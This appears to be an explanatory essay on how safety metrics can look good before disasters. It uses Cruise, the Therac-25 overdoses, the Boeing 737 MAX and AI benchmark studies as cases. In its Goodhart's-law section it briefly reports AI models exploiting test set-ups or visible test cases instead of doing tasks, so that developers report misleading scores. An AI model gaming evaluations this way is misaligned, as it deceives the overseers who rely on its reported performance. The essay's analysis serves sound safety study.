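# When AI and automated systems meet their developers' safety metrics and still fail catastrophically

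## What a safety metric is and how one can be met before a disaster

A safety metric is a quantity that people use as evidence of how safe a system is, such as a fleet's injury crashes per million miles. Cruise (2023), a driverless-taxi company controlled by General Motors, reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in a comparable setting. Months later, in October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

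Developers of machines and software often choose their own safety metrics. They decide what to count, over how much use, and what result is good enough for release. This practice predates the current wave of AI. The maker of a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine relied on such metrics in the 1980s, and makers of airliners, driverless cars and chatbots have done so since. When a disaster follows a good result, someone may have manipulated the metric, the metric may have been unrelated to the danger, or the system may have been about as safe as everyone thought and the victims were unlucky.

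### Metric, threshold, exposure and proxy

Suppose a company builds driverless delivery vans and wants to know whether they are safe enough to sell. Its metric is the number of collisions with people or other vehicles per million miles driven. The company decides in advance to sell the vans if the rate is no higher than 2, which is the threshold. It then runs the vans for 5 million miles. This distance is the exposure, the amount of use over which the company counts failures; for other systems, it might be flight hours or conversations. The vans have 6 collisions, or 1.2 per million miles, so the company starts selling them.

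Collisions are a proxy for deaths and serious injuries, which people mainly want to avoid, because 5 million miles will bring too few deaths to count. How well the proxy works depends on how collisions relate to those harms, which is fairly well known for human drivers. The research organisation RAND put reported injuries on American roads in 2013 at 2.3 million and deaths at 32,719, or about 70 injuries for each death. That ratio may not hold for a driverless van. A van that never scrapes a parked car but fails to recognise a person lying in the road would have few collisions, but a much larger share of them would be deadly.

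In aviation, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) also defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated exposure. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself while taxiing, with a limit of one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. The limit would be meaningless without the number of operations, because one departure is a good result over a million operations but a very bad one over fifty.

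A safety metric's result depends as much on its inputs as on its formula. Cruise counted 36 collisions in its million miles, about one every 28,000 miles. The usual figure for American drivers was one reported collision every 515,000 miles, which would mean the cars crashed about eighteen times as often as people do. Cruise reasonably rejected this benchmark because it leaves out the many minor crashes that nobody reports and includes many quiet rural miles. The company instead compared its cars with ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Its study of those drivers with two university institutes found at least one collision every 20,000 miles, roughly. Cruise's later announcement, *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, raised the cars' advantage from 54% to 65% because the estimate for the human drivers had changed.

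### Which disasters count as cases

For a disaster to count as a case in which a developer's own metric looked good and people came to grief anyway, four things must hold:

1. The developer chose the metric, or chose the inputs that decided its value.
2. The metric looked satisfactory before release or during use.
3. Severe harm followed.
4. People had taken the metric as evidence against harm of that kind.

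Deciding what people took a metric to cover requires judgement. If one of the vans catches fire while charging, it seems unfair to blame the collision rate, which was never evidence about fires. But if the company advertised without qualification that its 1.2 collisions per million miles proved the vans were safe, the fire falls within that claim.

Some well-known cases meet only some of these tests. A company may have had poor safety figures and gone ahead anyway, so the fault lay in its decision rather than in the measurement. Or a system with an excellent injury record may have repeatedly broken the same safety rule without yet hurting anybody. These cases are still useful, but they support narrower conclusions.

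### Bad luck or a bad metric

One disaster does not prove that a metric was bad. On American roads, about one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. Suppose the vans are that safe and the company knows it for certain. A fleet that covers 300 million miles a year will still kill about three people a year, and the first death could come in the first week. If twenty companies each drive 5 million miles with vans of this quality, they will have one death among them on average, and only the company that has it will be in the news. So anyone who collects cases by starting from disasters will include some that were bad luck.

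Three questions help to tell the difference: whether the metric counted this kind of failure, whether there was enough exposure to see it, and whether the test conditions resembled real use. Suppose that six weeks after the vans go on sale, one reverses out of a driveway and kills a child.

The engineers may have counted collisions using only sensors at the front of the van. If so, reversing accidents could not have raised the metric, and the 1.2 is not evidence about reversing. Such gaps are common in tests of AI systems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that developers use to score their systems. By their count, which they offer as indicative, 170 covered only dangers that the designers had listed beforehand, such as known tricks for getting a chatbot to misbehave,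 and two were designed in a way that could reveal unforeseen dangers.

Or perhaps the sensors covered every side, but the vans drove in reverse for only 2,000 of their 5 million miles, too few for a clean record to mean much. Even the full 5 million miles are too few to measure the death rate. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.05, so vans several times as deadly would probably also complete the test without one. Cruise conceded that its own record did not yet have much statistical power. One collision in its million miles had led to a reported injury, so a single further injury would have doubled the rate. A large total can also include few operations in the conditions that matter. In an example from Denney and Pai, a tenth of all aircraft taxi operations take place at dusk on a wet runway with poor visibility, so a million operations include only 100,000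 in those conditions.

Finally, the vans may have reversed many times, but at a depot where every adult wore a bright vest and there were no children. Chatbot tests also tend to differ from real use. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks relied on isolated single exchanges, although people often talk to chatbots at length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, describes an experiment on language models trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

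Even realistic test items can appear in different proportions than they do in real use. Yu and colleagues propose correcting for this by multiplying the share of each kind of harmful request that a model fails to refuse by that kind's share of real queries. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, a gap that looks modest. After the correction, the estimates were about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hateful or toxic requests. These figures estimate how often each kind of failure occurs, but not how much worse one kind is than the other.

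If all three answers are reassuring, bad luck becomes a serious explanation. If the vans had reversed for many millions of miles around ordinary families, and the company had recorded every accident and still found a low rate, one death would not be enough to prove its critics right. A second death a month later would strengthen their case somewhat.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a general form of this problem long before AI developers did. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so someone who writes an anxiety test cannot check the scores against anxiety itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the subject its name. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures.

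Whether a score is a good measure depends on what one infers from it. Collisions per million miles may be a very good measure of how often the vans hit things but a poor one of how likely they are to kill someone. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of an AI safety benchmark, makes the related point that safety decisions often depend on one component, and a single composite score cannot support a claim about that component.

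For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, reports that hardly anyone has validated a benchmark. The two findings are compatible because a benchmark's developers can argue that its tasks resemble real work, which is some evidence of validity, without anyone having checked the scores against what happens in use.

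The usual way to check a new test is to see whether its results agree with those of an established test of the same property. But if nobody has validated the established test, agreement may only mean that the two share a fault. Safety tests have a further problem, which Yu and colleagues call a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Designers first turn the idea of safety into a set of prompts, and then turn the replies into a number. Each step can lose part of that idea, so halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm.

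### Goodhart's law, gaming and honest failure

A metric can also start out valid and stop being valid because people come to rely on it. The classic example comes from Goodhart (1997), who recalls in *Whither Now?* working at the Bank of England around 1970 on a formula that tied the quantity of money to incomes and interest rates. The formula looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit. It broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart thinks this was largely because banks, now free to compete, offered much better rates on deposits. Similar formulas failed in other countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, Goodhart wrote that once a government uses a statistical pattern as a means of control,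 "that regularity will collapse".

This is Goodhart's law. Its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. Both versions are too strong if taken literally. In a first-person account in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart says only that such patterns "tend to" collapse, and describes the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation. He adds that authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation by those they regulate. A developer that sets its own safety threshold is both the authority and the regulated party.

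The law covers more than cheating. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, use an existing division into four types, which the vans can illustrate:

- In the regressional type, the company tests ten prototypes and picks the one with the lowest collision rate, part of which was luck.
- In the extremal type, the link between collisions and deaths holds at ordinary rates and fails at very low ones.
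- In the causal type, engineers prevent scrapes by making the vans park more slowly, which does nothing about deaths.
- In the adversarial type, somebody sets out to exploit the metric.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn against diagnosing a type from symptoms alone. A good score and a bad outcome can occur together with any of the types, so telling them apart requires evidence of the mechanism.

A safety metric can also be met before a disaster without any Goodhart effect. Suppose the vans had 12 collisions in their 5 million miles, a rate of 2.4 per million, and a manager relabelled six of them as "contacts" to bring the rate down to 1.2. That would be gaming the metric. But the rate would also be 1.2 if there had been only six collisions, the engineers had recorded each one faithfully, and nobody had thought about reversing. The metric would then be honestly met, yet tell a buyer nothing about the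 risk to a child in the driveway. An outside auditor with access to the logs would probably catch the relabelling but would confirm the honest figure, and the van would still reverse into the child because preventing that takes a different measurement.

An AI system can game a metric itself, without a person doing so. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, on advanced models that exploited the test set-up or the visible test cases instead of doing the task. The developer may then report the score in good faith, unaware that the system reached it by a shortcut.

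Honest operators can also make a metric less informative over time. Denney and Pai give an example of what safety engineers call practical drift. Operators who want to get aircraft off the runway sooner might let the self-steering system stray a little further from the centreline, or wait longer before switching it off when it falters. No accident follows, so the change looks justified, and they relax something else. The accident count stays at zero while the aircraft taxi at a higher risk than the authorities approved.

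## 1983 to 1993: The Therac-25 and the limits of testing for rare failures

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had a commercial version ready in late 1982 and installed eleven machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had no direct access to AECL's software development records, so they had to infer much of how the software was developed.

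AECL twice put a number on the machine's safety, once before the accidents and once after the second of them. Both numbers looked excellent.

### A machine that relied on its software

Electrons can treat only fairly shallow tumours. For deeper ones, the Therac-25 fired its electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter then evened out. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did. A turntable carried the equipment for each kind of treatment. One position held the target and filter, and another held magnets that spread the electron beam to a safe concentration. A third position, where the beam was never supposed to come on, held only a mirror that let the operator line up the patient using ordinary light. The main danger of such a machine is that the beam comes on at full strength while the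 turntable is in the wrong position.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when something was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One person wrote the software over several years, starting from code for an even older machine, and AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20. The company's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they pressed him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

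The borrowed code had hurt nobody on the Therac-20, largely because of that machine's hardware. After the accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, investigated why his centre's Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made unusual mistakes at the keyboard, and some of their corrections triggered the same software fault that had killed patients on the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, protective circuits stopped the beam, so the fault blew fuses but injured no one.

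### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, the rad being a unit of absorbed radiation. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those who receive it. Leveson and Turner give these estimates for the six accidents, all of which involved a small part of the body:

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
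| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April |

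The doses are rough, because clinics that later reproduced the faults measured very different amounts.

In Hamilton, the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed a key to proceed, and the machine shut down the same way each time until she had made five attempts. Retrying was normal practice. The machine stopped often, with a therapist at another clinic reporting an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and these malfunctions had never seemed to hurt anyone. In Tyler, the display showed 6 units of radiation when the operator had requested 202. The dose sensors could not accurately measure such a concentrated beam, so they gave a low reading during a huge overdose.

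AECL repeatedly ruled out an overdose. After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. In February 1986, the company sent the Yakima hospital two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the burn there, and said there had apparently been no similar injuries. It gave the Tyler physicist much the same assurance a month later, although it had known about the Hamilton accident since the previous summer.

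### The software faults

The Tyler accidents depended on how fast the operator typed:

1. She entered "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient needed electrons, and moved on to the bottom of the screen. The software took the entry as complete and began to set up the beam for X-rays. Setting the magnets that bend the beam took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds.
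3. The software was supposed to look for such corrections while it set the magnets. But it did so only while a certain marker was on, and it switched the marker off after the first of several short delays. It missed any later correction.
4. Another part of the program did read the correction, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The beam came on with X-ray settings and the turntable set for electrons. No part of the software compared the two.

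Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked out the cause with the operator after the second accident. He had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce the error at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that typing speed mattered.

The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. Before treatment, the software repeatedly ran a set-up routine, which checked the turntable only if a stored number was not zero. The routine added one to this number on each pass, but the number was stored in a single byte, which cannot hold more than 255. On every 256th pass it therefore returned to zero, and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at one of these moments, while the turntable was still in the mirror position. The full beam came on with no target and nothing to spread it. AECL corrected the error by making the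 software store a fixed nonzero number each time.

Nobody knows for certain which faults caused the first three accidents. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the Hamilton accident was probably an earlier case of the turntable fault.

### AECL's two numbers

In March 1983, AECL carried out a safety analysis using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a harmful event and works back through its possible causes. The analyst gives each basic cause a probability and combines them, multiplying when several independent causes must occur together and roughly adding when any one is enough. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ (four in a billion) to "Computer selects wrong mode", but its report did not justify either figure.

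AECL stated in its assumptions that extensive testing had reduced programming errors and that the analysis excluded any that remained. It also assumed that computer errors came from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as stray radiation. The two probabilities therefore seem to cover only a computer that breaks down, even though the boxes seem to describe what happened in Tyler, where the machine combined the settings of two modes. The computers in Tyler and Yakima were working properly and carrying out faulty instructions, so the chance of such an accident could have been one in a thousand without changing either figure.

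AECL produced the second number after the Hamilton accident. It could not reproduce the failure, but it suspected one of the three switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. It changed the design so that the computer could still identify the position if any one switch failed. The company then wrote to hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a claim that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. In its final report to the FDA on the accident, AECL conceded that it could not be sure of the cause.

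It is unclear how AECL arrived at this factor. In *Medical Devices*, a later account of the case, Leveson guesses that the company took the usual failure probability of such a switch, about 10⁻⁵, and multiplied it by the probability that other safeguards would fail too. If an accident used to require one failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and now requires two such independent failures, it becomes 100,000 times rarer. But this calculation covers only switch failures. AECL had no evidence that a switch had failed in Hamilton, and if Miller was right about the cause, better switches would not have prevented the overdose.

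The hospital in Yakima trusted AECL's claim of improved safety. AECL had modified the hospital's machine in early September 1985, and the first patient there received her overdose in December. The medical physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement in safety, the staff "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". They considered chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin, but eventually recorded the cause as unknown. This is direct evidence that a developer's safety metric delayed the discovery of a fault. It is less clear who relied on the 1983 probabilities, although Leveson counts AECL's risk assessments in general among the reasons for its complacency.

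Nothing suggests that AECL manipulated either figure, but it did have warnings. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device independent of the computer to verify the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install one at the time. The regulator also wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose-rate malfunction, so that the operator could not press a key to continue. AECL instead cut the permitted retries from five to three. The company had also found problems with the cursor-up key at two clinics in 1985 and thought it had fixed them, though nobody can say whether they were related to the Tyler fault.

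After the Tyler deaths, AECL proposed repairs and told the FDA that they improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The second Yakima overdose came less than four months later, before AECL had installed the repairs. The company's quality assurance manager said they would have prevented the accident.

### The zero-failure bound

AECL's first assumption was that testing had dealt with most programming errors. Two papers from 1993 examined how much testing software in general would need to justify probabilities as small as those in AECL's fault tree: Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both conclude that testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest safety requirements.

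The best result any test can give is no failures at all. Suppose that each trial of a system fails with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one trial passes is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean record would be a remarkable fluke. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, one can set the chance of such a fluke at 5%:

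(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. After 100 clean trials, the bound is about 3% (2.95% by the exact equation). The 95% refers to the reliability of the method, since a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

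For a machine that runs continuously, hours can replace trials in the calculation. If AECL's 2,700 hours had been free of failures and had resembled hospital use, the bound would have been 3/2,700, or one failure in 900 hours. The machine would have needed 750 million hours without a failure to support AECL's figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹, assuming that AECL meant it per hour.

Leveson writes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Thirty thousand treatments without an overdose would put an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the overdose rate. A machine that gives 40 treatments a day, 250 days a year, gives 10,000 a year, so even with this record, each machine could still have overdosed about one patient a year.

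Civil aviation has much stricter requirements, commonly less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system or 340 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

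Butler and Finelli ask instead how long a tester would wait to see the first failure. Their example system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, a standard ten times as strict. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Testing can support more modest requirements. British guidelines at the time told nuclear regulators never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when it has to act, such as by shutting down a reactor. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. Systems that seldom have to act can also be tested faster than they operate in real life. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a system receives one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second. Testing it would take only 16 days, compared with over a million years for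 a flight control system with the same requirement. The same formula gives a first estimate of how many miles a driverless car, or how many conversations a chatbot, must complete without a failure.

### When the bound does not hold

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent. Software usually does the same thing when it receives the same input in the same state, so repeating a test adds almost no information. If a tester runs 3,000 trials that are really 30 different trials repeated 100 times each, the bound appears to be 0.1% but is nearer 10%.

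The system must also stay the same. When engineers repair a fault, they create a slightly different system and may introduce a worse fault than the one they removed. Littlewood and Strigini argue that testing alone can justify confidence in a repair only if the new version runs for a long time without a failure. Earlier results still count to the extent that engineers can show the change did not affect them, which was difficult with the Therac-25 because its routines shared so much data.

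The third assumption is that test conditions resemble real use. A tester who types slowly and carefully could complete a million treatments on the Therac-25 without triggering the Tyler fault. The resulting bound of 3 in a million would be correct for slow typists but not for an experienced operator who corrects a mistake in a few seconds. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, which happened partly because the operator had become faster with practice.

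Finally, a failure enters the record only if somebody recognizes it. The Therac-25 displayed a low dose during some overdoses, hospitals attributed burns to other causes, and AECL told users that no other accidents had occurred. A record built from such reports could show no failures after several patients had received overdoses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to this issue. Computers had become fast enough for developers to simulate enormous numbers of trials, and the trustworthiness of the simulator and of the program that marks the results had become a more important source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini still thought their original conclusion held.

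### Attempts to avoid the testing

Since direct testing takes so long, engineers have looked for ways to infer a low failure rate from less of it. One is to fix each fault as it appears, record how the time between failures grows, and extrapolate. This works reasonably well for ordinary software. But the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs take longer to reach and bring less improvement. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures, and testing had taken about 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken about 70 times this new average. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six experimental programs to the failure rate that aviation requires, and estimated that finding the last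 fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testing can establish the first figure, and the second can be calculated from it. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Developers can learn how often versions fail together only by observing it, which for a very reliable system takes as long as testing the whole system would.

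### Evidence about design and process

The most serious objection to these results is that engineers don't judge a system by test results alone. They also consider who built it, how simple the design is, whether anyone has proved parts of it correct, and how similar products have performed. If this evidence already gives good reason to expect a low failure rate, a shorter test may be enough to confirm it.

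Littlewood and Strigini examined this reply with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor states a degree of belief beforehand and updates it as results arrive. An assessor who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of lasting as long again. A thousand hours without failure, for example, support a 50% chance of another thousand. An assessor who wants even odds of the system reaching a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

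A good development process can justify some of that belief, but less than one might hope. Suppose a company has used the same method for *n* earlier products and all of them met their targets. With no other information about the method, the estimated chance that the next product will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 90% after eight successes. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones and that the company knows the old ones succeeded. Establishing that they met a one-in-a-billion target would take a very long time. AECL could have cited the Therac-20 as a success without knowing that its circuits were masking a lethal fault.

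Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less information from the assessor. Ordinary Bayesian methods require beliefs about every possible failure rate, which few people can honestly provide. In a simple version of the conservative method, the assessor gives only the probability *θ* that the software has no dangerous faults, and the method makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice is evidence for this "probability of perfection", because its purpose is to avoid and remove faults, but that it does not show how often any remaining faults will cause failures.

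Suppose that the target is a failure rate of at most *b*. The least favourable assumption is that software with a dangerous fault fails at a rate just above *b*, because such software misses the target but is the most likely to pass the test. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the system meets the target is then at least:

*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ)

If *θ* is 90%, raising this confidence to 95% takes about 0.75/*b* trials, a quarter of what the zero-failure bound requires. For one failure per billion hours, that is still 750 million hours, or about 85,000 years. If *θ* is only 50%, the test must be almost as long as the zero-failure bound requires. An assessor who starts with a *θ* of 95% needs no testing, having already assumed the required confidence.

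The method is more useful for judging whether a system that has run without failure will get through another period of the same length. The least favourable fault is now one that causes a little less than one failure per period on average, rare enough to have escaped notice so far but common enough to appear soon. Even so, the chance of a second clean period is at least 97% if *θ* is 90%, and at least 83% if *θ* is 50%, whereas an assessor who knew nothing could claim only 50%. An operator could use this to expand a fleet in stages, using each clean stage to justify a somewhat longer one. But much of that 97% comes from the initial 90%, and evidence for such numbers is scarce. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting even basic facts, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

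Some safety engineers would rather not use these probabilities. In her retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) recalls that in 30 years of studying accidents involving software, she always found a risk assessment that had convinced decision makers that the accident could not happen. She recommends following the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify and therefore excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and in the following 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. By the zero-failure bound, that record implies at most about one loss in 18 years, so the improvement is real. But the programme changed much else, so the record does not show that excluding probabilities was the reason. Littlewood and Strigini reply to critics of this kind that a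 calculation is useful if it reveals how little anyone knows about a system before its release. AECL's calculations did not reveal this, because they left out the part the company knew least about.

The two sides agree more about design. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems so that nobody has to depend on extremely reliable software, for example by adding separate safety mechanisms, and Leveson has long argued for hardware protection against software errors. The FDA eventually required such protection from AECL. In February 1987 it declared the Therac-25 defective and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. The final repair plan that July included a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software was doing. Miller wrote afterwards that the FDA could not be certain it had found every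 software fault that might cause a wrong dose, but was confident the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

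## 2011 to 2020: Hazard ratings on the Boeing 737 MAX

AECL's fault tree covered computer breakdowns but not programming errors. Three decades later, Boeing analysed the hazards of a new airliner, the 737 MAX, and assumed that pilots would recognize a certain fault and correct it within seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, approved the MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

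The safety metric was the probability of a dangerous failure per flight hour. The maximum acceptable probability depended on how severe Boeing judged the failure to be.

### What MCAS did

Boeing began the MAX programme in 2011 to give the 737, first certified in 1967, more efficient engines. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the larger engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing countered this partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, later examined the certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that without such a correction the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling requirements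 at high speed.

MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It did so only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was above a set value. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them.

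Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. This makes sense when the plane is still close to a stall, but a sensor stuck on a high reading would trigger MCAS again after each correction, for as long as the pilots kept flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

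Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46 military tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power to lower the nose. The tanker's pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the controls.

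### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, but MCAS lowered the nose again, activating more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

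On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They noticed the stabilizer moving by itself, used two switches to cut power to its motor, and landed safely.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right. This crew discussed the cutout switches, which turn off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, after the second MCAS activation, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. With the motor off, a crew can move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabilizer is out of position. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder captured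 two brief corrections from the motor, so someone had probably switched it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

### From severity to a permitted failure rate

An aircraft maker starts with a functional hazard assessment, which lists what each function could do wrong and rates each failure by how badly it would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The rating determines how rare the failure must be. The maker then shows that the design is reliable enough, usually by calculating from the failure rates of its parts, because the zero-failure bound makes direct testing infeasible for the strictest limits.

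| Rating | Typical effects | Highest permitted rate | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, less backup or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | One reliable component may be enough |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | 1 in 10 million | Usually needs a backup |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | No single failure may cause it, however rare |

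Suppose that an angle sensor gives a false high reading once in 200,000 flight hours. A system that relies on this one sensor meets the limit for a major failure but exceeds the limit for a hazardous failure by a factor of 50. If the failure is rated catastrophic, the rules forbid the design. If the system instead compares two such sensors and shuts down when they disagree, it acts on a false reading only when both sensors give the same one at once. That would happen about once in 40 billion hours if the sensors failed independently. A change of one or two steps in the hazard rating can therefore decide whether an aircraft needs a second sensor, even when the estimated failure rate of the first stays the same.

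Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. This rating applied to the failure in both crashes. It did not require a second sensor, and the FAA accepted it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS neither compared sensors nor had a limit on its power that would have kept the effects of a failure within the rating.

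Boeing gave the failure a stricter rating, "hazardous", in conditions that airliners seldom enter, such as a steep, tightening turn. It met that rating's limit of one in 10 million by multiplying the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in such conditions at the time. The system itself could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often as the "major" rating allowed. The technical review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that manufacturers do not normally use it this way.

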